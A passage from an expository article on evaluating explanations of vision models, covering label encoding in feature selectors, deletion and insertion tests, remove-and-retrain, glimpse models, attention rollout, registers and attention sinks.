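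Hiding the chosen patches would not reveal this. In the second row, all three patches support "gull", and painting over them while keeping the locations fixed would change the score considerably. A location code is easier to detect, because changing the patches' content would not change the answer.

*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proved more generally that when a method selects features to explain the class a model predicts, the selected features can make that class look more probable than the full input does. In the paper's example, a hospital discharge note says that a patient "denies chest pain". The chance of readmission might be 55% based on the full note, but 80% based on a selection that omits "denies".

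A selection computed from the input alone cannot, on average, predict the true label better than the whole input does, provided that the reader's probabilities are correct. One-sided selection can therefore inflate confidence on particular images without improving the model's predictions overall. The researchers tested methods that compute importance scores, including Grad-CAM, on heart traces, retinal photographs and hospital notes, but they did not test glimpse models. Nothing forces Saccader's selector to favour a single class, although its second training stage moves it in that direction by teaching it to list first the patches with the strongest response to any category.

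### Keeping the reader independent of the selector

Encoding depends on a reader that has adapted to its selector, so Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proposed checking selections with a reader that has not. Their method, EVAL-X, trains a separate reader on random selections, in effect tossing a coin to decide whether to keep each pixel. The pattern of hidden pixels therefore carries no information about the label, and the reader has to learn from the pixel values. The researchers then give this reader the selections they want to check. Training a new reader on those selections would not work, because it could learn the code.

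REAL-X uses the same idea during training. Its reader learns from random selections only, and its selector learns to choose features that help that reader. On MNIST, the two kinds of reader gave very different results:

| Method | Accuracy with its own reader | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

EVAL-X did little better than guessing among ten digits when given the single pixels that L2X selected. INVASE's accuracy also dropped, but encoding may not explain the whole drop. Jethani and colleagues think INVASE trained poorly and selected much the same pixels for every digit. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% when scored by EVAL-X. Two radiologists compared the methods' selections on 50 of the X-rays and nearly always ranked REAL-X first. Their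 ranking is evidence that REAL-X's selections look plausible to experts, but the EVAL-X scores are more direct evidence of whether the selected pixels contain the answer.

EVAL-X has a weakness when selections are very small. In its training, a coin toss decides whether to keep each of the 784 pixels, so about 392 remain and almost never just one. L2X's single pixels are therefore quite unlike the inputs EVAL-X was trained on. The conclusion about L2X still holds, since no single pixel could identify ten digits, but in less extreme cases a low score may be partly due to EVAL-X's own errors. For the data with eleven features, the researchers trained a separate model on each of the 2,048 possible subsets and found that EVAL-X scored selections only slightly too low. Images have too many possible subsets for this check.

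EVAL-X can also miss encoding. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes highlights for film reviews built from statistical associations between words and labels. The only information used from the model being explained was its predicted label. These highlights passed at every length tested, from 10 to 100 words. An independent reader is likely to accept them because words associated with a label do support it. The gull-favouring patches in the constructed example would probably pass for the same reason.

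*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding in a way that covers these subtler cases. A selection encodes if the fact that the selector chose those inputs provides information about the label beyond what their values provide. Suppose that a selector picks gull-like patches only when the whole photograph favours "gull". The choice is then evidence for "gull" beyond anything in the patches, so it counts as encoding. A selection that does not encode contains all the informative inputs that went into producing it, which is what people usually assume about a set of boxes.

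Puli and colleagues proved that EVAL-X and two other scores can rate selections that encode the answer as high as, or higher than, selections that don't. Their own score, STRIPE-X, reliably rates selections without encoding higher. They used it to find encoding in explanations that language models wrote for their judgements of film reviews.

Ellinson and colleagues tried to remove the code while training the selector and reader together. Their method, also called Hide&Seek, replaces hidden features with random values from the data, so that the reader cannot easily detect which features the selector hid. It identified the switch feature in more than 99% of cases, even when the features were strongly correlated. They argue that leakage is impossible, but only for an idealised version that keeps or replaces each feature completely and draws replacements that fit the kept features. The working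 version blends real and random values and draws each replacement independently.

The argument also assumes that the set of kept features is fixed, but the selector chooses a new set for each input. Suppose a value is positive half the time and the selector keeps it only when it is positive. Half of the replacements will also be positive, so the reader receives a positive value 75% of the time, which no longer matches the original distribution. This reveals some information, though far less than a visible "hidden" symbol would. Photographs are a further problem because independently drawn pixels look like static, which a reader could easily distinguish from an intact patch.

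### The missing tests on glimpse models

The lemmas, the theorem on switch features and the accuracy figures all concern feature selectors. For glimpse models, the equations show which designs allow the choice of location to carry the answer, but not whether a trained model uses it that way. A limited search found papers that propose glimpse models but no direct test of encoding in one. Such tests may exist, but they are not standard when developers evaluate these models.

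Developers more often compare learned glimpses with random ones. In *A Probabilistic Hard Attention Model For Sequentially Observed Scenes* (2021), for example, the proposed model was more accurate than a version that placed its glimpses at random. If a design like DRAM, whose selector has a wide view, gave a similar result, the reason could be that the chosen patches contain better evidence or that the choice of location itself helps convey the answer.

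A more direct test of DRAM would give the trained reader the real coordinates with blank patches. If it still identified the digits more often than chance, the coordinates would contain some information about the digits. Replacing the patches with ones from a different image at the same coordinates would show whether the reader relies more on the patches or the coordinates when they conflict.

Saccader would be even easier to test for one-sided selection, because it computes logits for all 361 patches before choosing any. One could average the logits over all the patches and over the chosen six, then count the images on which the two averages predict different categories. Some disagreement would be harmless, since a good selector should leave out uninformative background. One would therefore examine the images where many of the omitted patches strongly favoured another category.

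## Testing glimpses by hiding them or showing nothing else

Researchers can test any record of where a model looked by altering the image, whether or not encoding is a concern. A *deletion test* removes the regions marked as important and measures how far the output falls. An *insertion test* shows only those regions and measures how far the output recovers. Both tests need a *sham control*, which applies the same change to random regions of the same size, because hiding any large part of a photograph usually lowers the output somewhat.

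Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, set out both tests for heat maps. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
2. Set the highest-ranked batch to zero and record the probability that the model now gives to its original answer.
3. Remove the next batch, and continue until the image is blank.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

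A good map produces a steep fall and therefore a small area. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the sharp pixels in the same order, so a good map produces a large area.

Suppose that a photograph of a gull has five equal regions and that a map ranks them. These invented scores are the probability of "gull" after each step:

| Share removed or restored | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
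|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map's order | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.245 |
| Deletion, random order | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.535 |
| Insertion, map's order | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.750 |
| Insertion, random order | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.490 |

To get the area, one averages the scores at the two ends of each step, multiplies by the step's width of 0.2, and adds the results. The comparison between the deletion area of 0.245 and 0.535 supports the map. A deletion area of 0.245 means little by itself, because a fragile network would lose its answer whatever one removed.

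Specialists still recommend these tests. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) advises people who make heat maps of tissue images to check the maps' faithfulness with insertion and deletion scores or by retraining. It also advises them to check how much the maps overlap with regions that experts have outlined, although this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

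Accuracy figures reported after one, two or three glimpses already give a rough insertion curve for a glimpse model. Deletion is more awkward because the selector may move its windows if it receives the damaged image, so the tester has to decide whether to keep them in their original positions.

### Saccader's patches and another network's errors

Elsayed and colleagues ran a deletion test on the patches that Saccader chose. They set every pixel in those patches to zero and gave the damaged photograph to a separate network, ResNet-v2-50, which had already learned to classify whole ImageNet photographs. For comparison, they hid patches chosen in other ways:

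- The random policy picked locations uniformly across the image.
- Two edge-based policies picked the patches where a standard edge filter had the highest mean or the highest variance.
- The ordered-logit policy picked the patches with the largest score for any category.
- A version of DRAM, trained on ImageNet, supplied its own glimpses. The researchers restricted its classifier to sharp 77-pixel patches and the average colour of the wider views, so that its boxes would be about as informative as Saccader's.

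Hiding Saccader's patches reduced the ResNet's accuracy more than hiding the patches from any other policy. The researchers trained the models from five random starting points. They called the drop in accuracy substantial, but plotted it against the hidden area without giving a table of values.

This is good evidence that the patches are informative, because a network with a different design and different weights did badly without them. But the test didn't measure whether hiding the patches changed Saccader's own answer. Suppose Saccader puts one patch on a gull's head and another on the water, and its "gull" score comes almost entirely from the water. The ResNet might still fail when the head is hidden, because the ResNet relies on heads.

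In a second comparison, which is a closer test of Saccader, Elsayed and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy against the area its glimpses covered. Saccader was the most accurate for any given area, so its patches were enough for a correct answer more often than those the other models chose. Part of that advantage could come from the image network rather than the choice of patches, because the random and ordered-logit policies used the network from before the final stage of joint training.

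### Revealing a photograph piece by piece

*A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* describes an insertion test in which the same network produces the attention map and classifies the image. The network is DINO, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. It divides a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 tokens. An extra token collects information from all the others, and a simple, separately trained classifier uses it to name the category.

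DINO first processes the whole photograph. For each patch, the researchers take the largest attention weight from the extra token across the last layer's parallel attention maps. They place a window of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 tokens on the highest value in the resulting map, suppress that area, and repeat until they have ten windows. They call these simulated saccades, although no eye or camera moves.

In later passes, DINO receives only the tokens revealed so far, and the researchers record its accuracy after each window. The control uses randomly placed windows.

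Accuracy rose with every policy, but it rose much faster when attention guided the windows, especially over the first few. The attention-guided windows overlapped more and so revealed fewer tokens than the random ones, which makes their advantage more convincing. Showing less than half of the pixels recovered most of the full-image accuracy, but recovering all of it required showing nearly the whole image.

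The gap between the two curves narrowed as more of the photograph became visible. This must happen eventually because both policies end up revealing the same picture. Nine well-spaced windows of 5 by 5 tokens would cover the entire grid, while ten of the smaller windows can cover at most 46% of it. Comparing policies is therefore most informative at the start, when little is visible. After ten large windows, there might be almost no difference between a good policy and a random one.

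The choice of layer also mattered. Windows guided by maps from DINO's first layer did worse than chance, those guided by the second layer did better than chance, and accuracy improved sharply after the third. The same network produced all of these maps from the same photograph, so a model has no single "attention map" that one test can validate.

DINO classified a larger share of images correctly after at least one of the ten windows than it did when shown full images. This result is easy to overinterpret, because ten attempts give more chances of a lucky answer than one. The researchers suggest that the full picture may dilute the most distinctive regions, but they also warn about noise, because DINO usually classified the images it recognised only along the way correctly at just a few steps.

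This design tests DINO itself, which the ResNet test could not do for Saccader. The highly weighted tokens are often enough for DINO to produce the right label, but other tokens might have been enough too, so the test does not show that DINO's answer on the full photograph depended on the highly weighted ones.

### Blanked pixels and retraining

Deletion tests give a network pictures unlike any in its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and the first network failed mainly because the input was unfamiliar.

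Other ways of filling the hidden area have their own problems. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may answer "balloon" when shown an oval region on a plain background. They used a blurred background for insertion to avoid such sharp outlines. For deletion they kept a constant colour, because a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred region contained.

Hooker and colleagues proposed "remove and retrain" (*ROAR*) to deal with unfamiliar input. The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the map marked important pixels, the new network should perform poorly. The researchers trained five networks for each setting and compared the results with those from random rankings. Three common kinds of heat map were worse than random rankings at identifying important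 pixels, though they had appeared to work when tested without retraining.

ROAR's main weakness is that it replaces the network under test. If the gull classifier relies on water, and the tester hides the water in every training photograph, a new network will learn to use the beak. It will still recognise gulls, so a map that correctly marked the water will get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model differs from the original, but argue that when accuracy does drop, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too.

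Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that this inference can fail. Their proof uses an image with two pixels, of which only the first determines the label. One map marks the first pixel for some models and the second for others, so it contains information about the model. Another map marks the first pixel for every model, so it contains no information about the model. The second map still gets a better ROAR score, because removing the first pixel always removes the information that determines the label. ROAR can therefore give a map a good score for marking what is informative in the data. The ResNet test on Saccader's patches has the same limitation.

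The shape of the removed area also matters. Song and colleagues removed pixels from photographs of 200 bird species, without using the picture or the model to choose which ones. When they removed 50% of the pixels and retrained, accuracy was 70.99% if the pixels were scattered at random and 28.15% if they formed a single random rectangle. When they removed 90%, accuracy was 61.95% for scattered pixels and 5.33% for a rectangle. A network can recover the picture from the many pixels left around scattered gaps, but a rectangle may remove the whole bird.

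They then smoothed real heat maps, which makes the marked areas more like blocks. Smoothing uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 74 to 76 of 81 comparisons, depending on the filter. Glimpse windows are already blocks, so a control of scattered pixels would be misleading. The sham regions should be windows of the same size, with the same amount of overlap.

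Retraining also reintroduces a form of encoding. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the label is whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, the tester blanks it, and the new network learns the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good map fails the test. On small photographs in ten classes, a network that received only the pattern of removed pixels reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one that received full images. EVAL-X avoids learning such a code by training on random selections.

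Rong and colleagues' remedy, *ROAD*, makes the removal hard to notice. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, adds a little noise, and tests the original network without retraining. To check consistency, they ranked eight kinds of map twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.01 with a constant fill to 0.58 with the new fill. Retraining changed the rankings little once the fill was less visible, which is a good reason to skip it.

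ROAD does not remove the preference for blocks, since smoothing the maps improved its scores in 76 to 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons. It would probably also work less well on large windows, because filling a 77-pixel hole from its edges produces a smooth smear that a network could tell apart from feathers or grass. With vision transformers, the tester can instead leave tokens out altogether, as the saccade study did, so there is no hole to fill. The network may still be unused to partial pictures.

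### Evidence that appears twice

If a model can recognize a gull from either the beak or the water alone, a deletion test that removes one region at a time misses both cues. Retraining makes this worse, because the new network can also learn cues that the old one ignored. Hooker and colleagues expected accuracy to hold steady until the last copy of a cue was removed and then drop sharply, so they tested removing from 10% to 90% of each image.

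Insertion tests handle redundant cues better, since each cue produces the answer when it appears alone. Another option is to hide regions in random combinations, which is how RISE makes its heat maps. It generates 4,000 to 8,000 masks, records the model's score under each one, and gives every pixel the average score from the masks that leave it visible.

In a simplified version of the gull example, each region is visible half the time, and the score is 1 if the beak or the water is visible and 0 otherwise. The average score is 1.00 when the beak is visible and 0.50 when it is hidden, because the water is then visible half the time. For a patch of empty sky, the average is 0.75 either way. Hiding random combinations of regions therefore identifies the beak, which hiding one region at a time would have missed. The method requires thousands of runs per image, all on pictures with parts missing.

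The simplest precaution when testing a glimpse record is to hide groups of windows as well as single ones, especially when the windows overlap as heavily as Saccader's.

### The middle of the picture

People tend to put the subject of a photograph near the middle. A policy that always chose the middle window would often uncover part of the subject, so it would beat a policy that chose windows at random, even though it ignored the image. Beating random choice is therefore weak evidence that a policy finds the relevant parts of each picture.

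In the saccade study, the researchers cut out a single window of 48 by 48 pixels, about 2% of the picture, and gave it to a ResNet-50 that had no part in choosing it. They compared DINO's windows with random ones, with the exact centre, and with windows from two models that predict where people look. DINO's windows gave the highest accuracy. An older gaze model called GBVS, which uses simple features such as colour and contrast, beat random windows but did worse than the centre. Without the comparison to the centre, GBVS would have appeared to find informative places.

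Elsayed and colleagues did not include a centre policy in their comparison, so it isn't clear how much of Saccader's advantage came from favouring the middle of the image. The edge-based policies don't answer this, because edges can be anywhere, including in the background. A centre policy with several glimpses would need to spread them out, since six copies of the same window contain no more information than one. One could draw the windows at random from near the middle and match their overlap to that of the real glimpses.

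### Changing the scene instead of blanking it

Researchers studying game-playing programs met these problems early because they used heat maps to explain what the programs had learned. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about a program's behaviour that relied on heat maps. Forty of these claims went beyond describing where the program focused and tried to explain its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

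Atrey and colleagues tested claims like these with a version of the Atari games that let them edit the game's state. For instance, they could move a wall of bricks and the game would draw a normal screen, whereas blanking pixels produces a screen that could never occur in play.

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. One heat map was bright around such a gap, which seemed to support a popular claim that the program had learned to aim at gaps. If the claim were true, the bright area should have followed the gap when the bricks moved. Instead, it faded when the researchers moved the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

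This counts against the general claim about gaps, but the map may still have been accurate. The program could have learned to respond to a gap in only one part of the screen. If so, an accurate map should fade when the gap moves elsewhere.

In *Amidar*, a maze game, the heat map often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers reset the score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes altered how many points the program earned, usually because it died early, but the score's brightness on the map hardly changed. The map correctly marked something that affected play, but it was almost no help in predicting when the program would fail.

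The researchers also tested their own impression that the heat map marked enemies more brightly when they came close. In 1,000 frames of play they found no consistent relation between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect. They concluded that heat maps are useful for finding hypotheses but cannot confirm them. The experiments cover one type of program in two games, so they do not show how often hypotheses drawn from heat maps are wrong. But the method also carries over to photographs, where an editor can replace water with sand rather than a grey rectangle.

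### Tests made for glimpse policies

Glimpse models allow some tests that heat maps do not, because the tester can move the windows without damaging the picture, so every patch that reaches the reader is still a real piece of a photograph.

A *swap test* runs the model on an image using the glimpse coordinates it chose for a different image. The swapped glimpses have the model's typical spacing, overlap and preference for the centre, so the test controls for all three. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time with its own glimpses, 68% with swapped ones and 55% with random ones. Of the 20-point advantage over random glimpses, 13 points then come from placement patterns the model uses on most images, and 7 from fitting the glimpses to the particular image. In the face networks of Harvey and colleagues, the first glimpse lands in the same place on every image, so swapping it would change nothing.

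For DRAM, a swap can also reveal encoding, if the wrong answers tend to match the image that supplied the coordinates.

Shuffling the glimpses tests whether their order matters. It cannot change Saccader's final answer, which is a plain average over the glimpses. In a model with a running state, such as RAM, accuracy could drop because the reader uses the order, or only because the new order is unfamiliar. Retraining the reader on shuffled sequences would remove the unfamiliarity but, as with ROAR, would test a different reader.

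A tester can check whether a glimpse mattered by dropping it and keeping the others where they were. For Saccader this takes only arithmetic, since the answer without one patch is the average of the remaining five. Models with a running state may be sensitive to the number of glimpses. Elsayed and colleagues found that their version of DRAM became less accurate when given more glimpses than in training. For such models, the tester can instead replace the glimpse with a patch from a random place, which keeps the number the same.

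The last test alters only the parts of the picture that no glimpse covered, and needs two runs. In the first run, the glimpses stay where they were, so the answer can change only if the model has a direct route to the altered parts, such as AdaptiveNN's blurred view of the whole image. Saccader has no such route, so its answer cannot change. In the second run, the selector chooses the glimpses again using the altered picture. If Saccader's answer changes this time, the altered background must have affected it through the choice of glimpses.

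Elsayed and colleagues report a result relevant to this indirect route. Saccader was much less accurate when they trained it without the part that combines information from neighbouring patches. Content around the patches therefore helps the model to choose well in general, but comparing the two trained models cannot show for which photographs the surroundings decided the answer.

Elsayed and colleagues replace the entire glimpse policy with a random or rule-based one, as does *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*. Neither reports swapping or shuffling glimpses, removing a single glimpse, or changing only the regions without glimpses. Other groups may have run these more specific tests, which in their basic form need no retraining and could use existing models.

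## What soft attention weights leave out

A heat map of soft attention shows only the weights, which are one part of a longer calculation. For one attention *head* of a vision transformer, the output is:

softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

- *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables with one row per token. The head multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get its *query*, its *key* and its *value*. Each query and each key is a list of *d* numbers.
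- *QK*ᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens. The score is high when one token's query points in a similar direction to the other token's key. Dividing by √*d* stops the scores from growing as the lists get longer.
- The softmax turns each token's row of scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1.
- Multiplying by *V* mixes the tokens' values in those proportions.

Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer combines their outputs and adds the result to the token's previous value through a *residual connection*. A small network then processes every token separately. After the last layer, the classifier usually uses only the *class token*, an extra token that collects information from the others. A typical heat map shows the weight the class token gave each patch in the last layer, averaged over the heads.

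### Weights and values

A patch's contribution to a head's output is its weight multiplied by its value vector. In this invented example, the class token draws on two patches of a gull photograph:

| Patch | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.40 |
| Beak | 0.2 | (4, 3) | (0.80, 0.60) | 1.00 |

The water has four times the beak's attention weight but contributes less than half as much, because its value vector is a tenth as long. A heat map of the weights would highlight the water.

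The direction of the value vector matters too. Suppose the later layers add the first number to the score for "gull". The beak then adds 0.80 to the gull score and the water adds 0.24. If the beak's value vector were (−4, 3), the beak's attention weight and the vector's length would be the same, but the beak would lower the gull score.

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether an image region counts for or against the model's answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, give examples from a model that answers questions about photographs. When they removed the 10% of image regions with the largest weights, the model sometimes became more confident in its original answer. In those cases the regions had lowered the model's confidence, though a person reading the attention map would have taken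 them as the reason for the answer.

### What a late token stands for

In the first layer, each token represents its own patch. By the last layer, every token has repeatedly taken in information from others, so a weight on the sky token does not necessarily show that the model is using information from the sky.

The mixing is only partial, because the residual connection carries each token's earlier content forward. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) trained a simple linear model to predict each token's original position in the image from the final layer of DINOv2, a successor to DINO. For ordinary tokens, the linear model predicted the exact position 41.7% of the time, with an average error of 0.79, apparently measured in patches. Most late tokens therefore retain fairly good information about their original position, but they can also contain information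 from elsewhere in the image.

*Attention rollout*, a method that Abnar and Zuidema published in 2020, tries to trace the mixing back to the original patches. It has three steps:

1. Average the heads in each layer, which gives one table of weights per layer.
2. Add 1 to each token's weight on itself to represent the residual connection, then halve everything so that each row adds up to 1 again.
3. Multiply the tables of all the layers together. This adds up every path from the class token back to each patch.

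Suppose a picture has two patches, beak and sky, and the network has two layers. In the first layer, the class token gives each patch a weight of 0.5, the sky token gives 0.8 to the beak and 0.2 to itself, and the beak token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the class token gives 0.1 to the beak and 0.9 to the sky. A map of the class token's second-layer weights therefore shows almost all the weight on the sky.

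Rollout gives the beak 0.05 for the direct path in the second layer, 0.18 for the path through the sky token, and 0.125 for what the class token received from the beak in the first layer. These add up to 0.355, compared with 0.395 for the sky. The beak's share of the map rises from 10% to 47%.

Rollout tracks information across layers better, but it depends on strong assumptions. It treats all heads as equally important and assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute half each. It ignores the small networks between attention steps and also the value vectors, and leaving out the value vectors means the error in the water and beak example can recur at every layer. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, add that averaging the heads can blur important patterns and that the result is not specific to any class. Rollout gives the same map whether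 one asks why the network favoured "gull" or why it did not choose "crow".

Gradient methods measure how much the score of a particular class would change if a given attention weight rose slightly. For one head, this gradient is the patch's value vector multiplied by the direction in which the output would have to move to raise the score. Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives a signed estimate of the patch's contribution. In the gull example, with the first number counting as support, the products are 0.24 for the water and 0.80 for the beak, or −0.80 if the beak counts against "gull".

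Chefer and colleagues published two methods of this type in 2021. According to Liu and colleagues, one multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. The other replaces the weight with a *relevance* score, computed by dividing the class score among the parts of the network that produced it, layer by layer, back towards the input. Unlike rollout, both therefore take account of value vectors and the chosen class. Liu and colleagues found that raw attention was among the worst of nine methods at getting the sign right, and that multiplying by the gradient helped a lot. But a gradient describes only the effect of a small change, so it may not predict well what happens when a patch is removed entirely.

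### Bright spots on empty background

Some tokens receive a lot of attention even though their patches show nothing of interest. Darcet and colleagues began studying them after an algorithm that finds objects in feature maps worked well with DINO but poorly with DINOv2. DINOv2's attention maps had isolated bright spots, mostly on plain background. The tokens at these spots had vectors roughly ten times as long as those of other tokens, and made up 2.37% of all tokens in one large model. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

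These tokens contained less information about their own patches. The linear model identified their position only 22.8% of the time, and another model reconstructed their pixels less accurately. But they contained more information about the whole image. A classifier given one token named the type of aircraft correctly 79.1% of the time with a long token and 17.1% with an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

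A bright spot over the sky in an attention map may mark a token that holds something else the network uses, such as a summary of the whole photograph, so it does not show that the network uses the sky. Deleting that token and painting over that piece of sky are different interventions and could have quite different effects.

The remedy was to add a few *registers*, extra learned tokens that belong to no patch and are discarded at the end. With registers, the long patch tokens disappeared. On one standard collection of photographs, the object-finding algorithm's success rate rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2, but it fell slightly with another network, OpenCLIP. Later designs have adopted registers. *ViT-5* (2026) uses four in every model and reports cleaner maps. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gets a similar effect without retraining by editing the activity of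 the neurons that produce the long tokens.

A cleaner attention map can still be incomplete. In a smaller test on aircraft, a classifier reached 71.1% accuracy from a register alone, close to the 73.3% reached from a long patch token in a network without registers. The summary of the image had moved into the register, which has no position in the image, so a map drawn over the patches cannot show how much the class token took from the register.

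### Attention sinks in vision-language models

In a vision-language model, the language model's image tokens usually come from a vision transformer. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that the language model gave large attention weights to the same few background tokens whether it was processing the word "knife" or "cup". The vectors of these *visual attention sinks* had extreme values in the same few dimensions as the vector of the start-of-text token, a well-known sink in language models.

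Kang and colleagues blocked the text tokens from attending to the sinks, and performance hardly changed. Blocking the same number of random image tokens, which works as a sham control, lowered performance considerably. They also measured the length of each token's weighted value, as in the gull example, and found that the sinks contributed much less than other image tokens.

The softmax helps explain why sinks are useful. A head's weights must add up to 1, even when no token contains useful information for that head. If the head puts most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the output, even though the attention map shows a very bright spot at that token.

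*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between attention weight and contribution to the output in ten vision-language models. It counts an image token as a sink if the token received at least 100 times an equal share of the attention and lay outside the object the question was about. Seven models had strong sinks. In four of these, at the layer where sinks were strongest, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output, measured by vector length.

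A token becomes a sink because its key points in nearly the same direction as the key of the main sink in the text. When the researchers gave this key to eight random image tokens, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. With a random key of the same length, they received at most 9%.

The researchers then edited the sinks' keys in the four models and left the queries and values unchanged. The freed weight went back to the text sink. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, but the attention map changed far more. Before the edit, the image token with the most weight was never on the object in question. Afterwards, it was on the object in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. This happened because the sinks no longer outranked the object, even though the object had gained no attention.

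Some sinks do contribute to the output, however. Most layers in Gemma-4 can attend only a limited distance back through the text and image tokens, and the text sink is often too far away. Some image tokens act as sinks instead, but their value vectors are of ordinary size, and they supply most of the attention output in those layers. Removing them changed the model's output noticeably.

Researchers also disagree about sinks that come from the vision transformer. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, report that its long tokens become a separate kind of sink in the language model. Each received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 1.27% for sinks that arise in the language model and 0.15% for other image tokens. When the team translated these long tokens into words, the results included terms such as "cat" for pictures of cats. A model given only these tokens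 did well on questions about the whole scene, while removing them improved performance on questions about details. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports instead that the language model largely disregards the long tokens and forms its own sinks separately. On either account, a bright spot alone does not show whether a token is a useful summary or almost empty.

### The dispute over text models

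Researchers working on text models had already argued about whether attention weights explain a model's answers. Jain and Wallace started the dispute in 2019, using models with one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence. Tutek and Šnajder describe the dispute.

Jain and Wallace assumed that if attention weights measure importance, they should agree with other measures of importance, but found that they did not correlate. This is a reason to be cautious about treating attention weights as importance, but it isn't conclusive because the other measures are also imperfect, as Grad-CAM is for images.

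In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace assumed that if the attention weights explain an answer, changing them should change it. But when they shuffled or replaced a trained model's weights, the model often gave the same answer with nearly the same confidence. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that still gave the same prediction, and found some that fell mostly on irrelevant words. They argued that if two sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither can be the explanation.

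Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an answer can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second set of weights does not discredit the first. This seems right for a photograph in which either the beak or the water is enough to support the answer. The argument is less convincing when the alternative weights fall on words that have nothing to do with the task.

Their other objection was that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights after training without changing the rest of the model. They thought it would be fairer to test whether training could produce a model that uses such weights. They trained models to match the original predictions while making their attention as different as possible, and found that training seldom reached the misleading patterns. Tutek and Šnajder think this result is hard to interpret, because copying the original model's mistakes pushes the new model towards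 the same cues, and because a large difference in weights could mean either a misleading explanation or a second valid one. They also cite Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to move attention away from chosen words without losing accuracy. Deliberate training can therefore produce misleading weights, even if ordinary training seldom does.

One problem with attention weights in the text models applies almost unchanged to vision. The recurrent network in those models mixed each word with its neighbours before the attention layer weighted it, so each weight applied to a word together with its context. A vision transformer also mixes its tokens, and does so in every layer.

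The finding that attention weights hardly matter in text models carries over less well to vision transformers. In the text models, the recurrent network had already passed information between words, so the attention layer could be fairly dispensable. In a vision transformer, attention is the only step that passes information between tokens. Limited changes to the weights can still have little effect on the answer. Editing the sinks' keys made the attention map look very different, but the answers stayed nearly the same. Those edits mainly changed the weights on tokens with small value vectors, so they do not show that all the weights are interchangeable.

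### When copying the pattern is enough

The best evidence that attention weights matter comes from *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024). They took a teacher network that had learned, without labels, to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet photographs, and used its attention weights to train a student network to classify the photographs. In *attention copy*, the student uses the teacher's attention weights in every head and layer but learns everything else from scratch. In *attention distillation*, the student computes its own weights, and training penalises it when they differ from the teacher's.

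| How the network learned to classify | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 83.0 |
| With attention copied from the teacher | 85.1 |
| With attention distilled from the teacher | 85.7 |
| By continuing to train the teacher itself | 85.7 |
| With attention copied from an untrained network | 72.7 |

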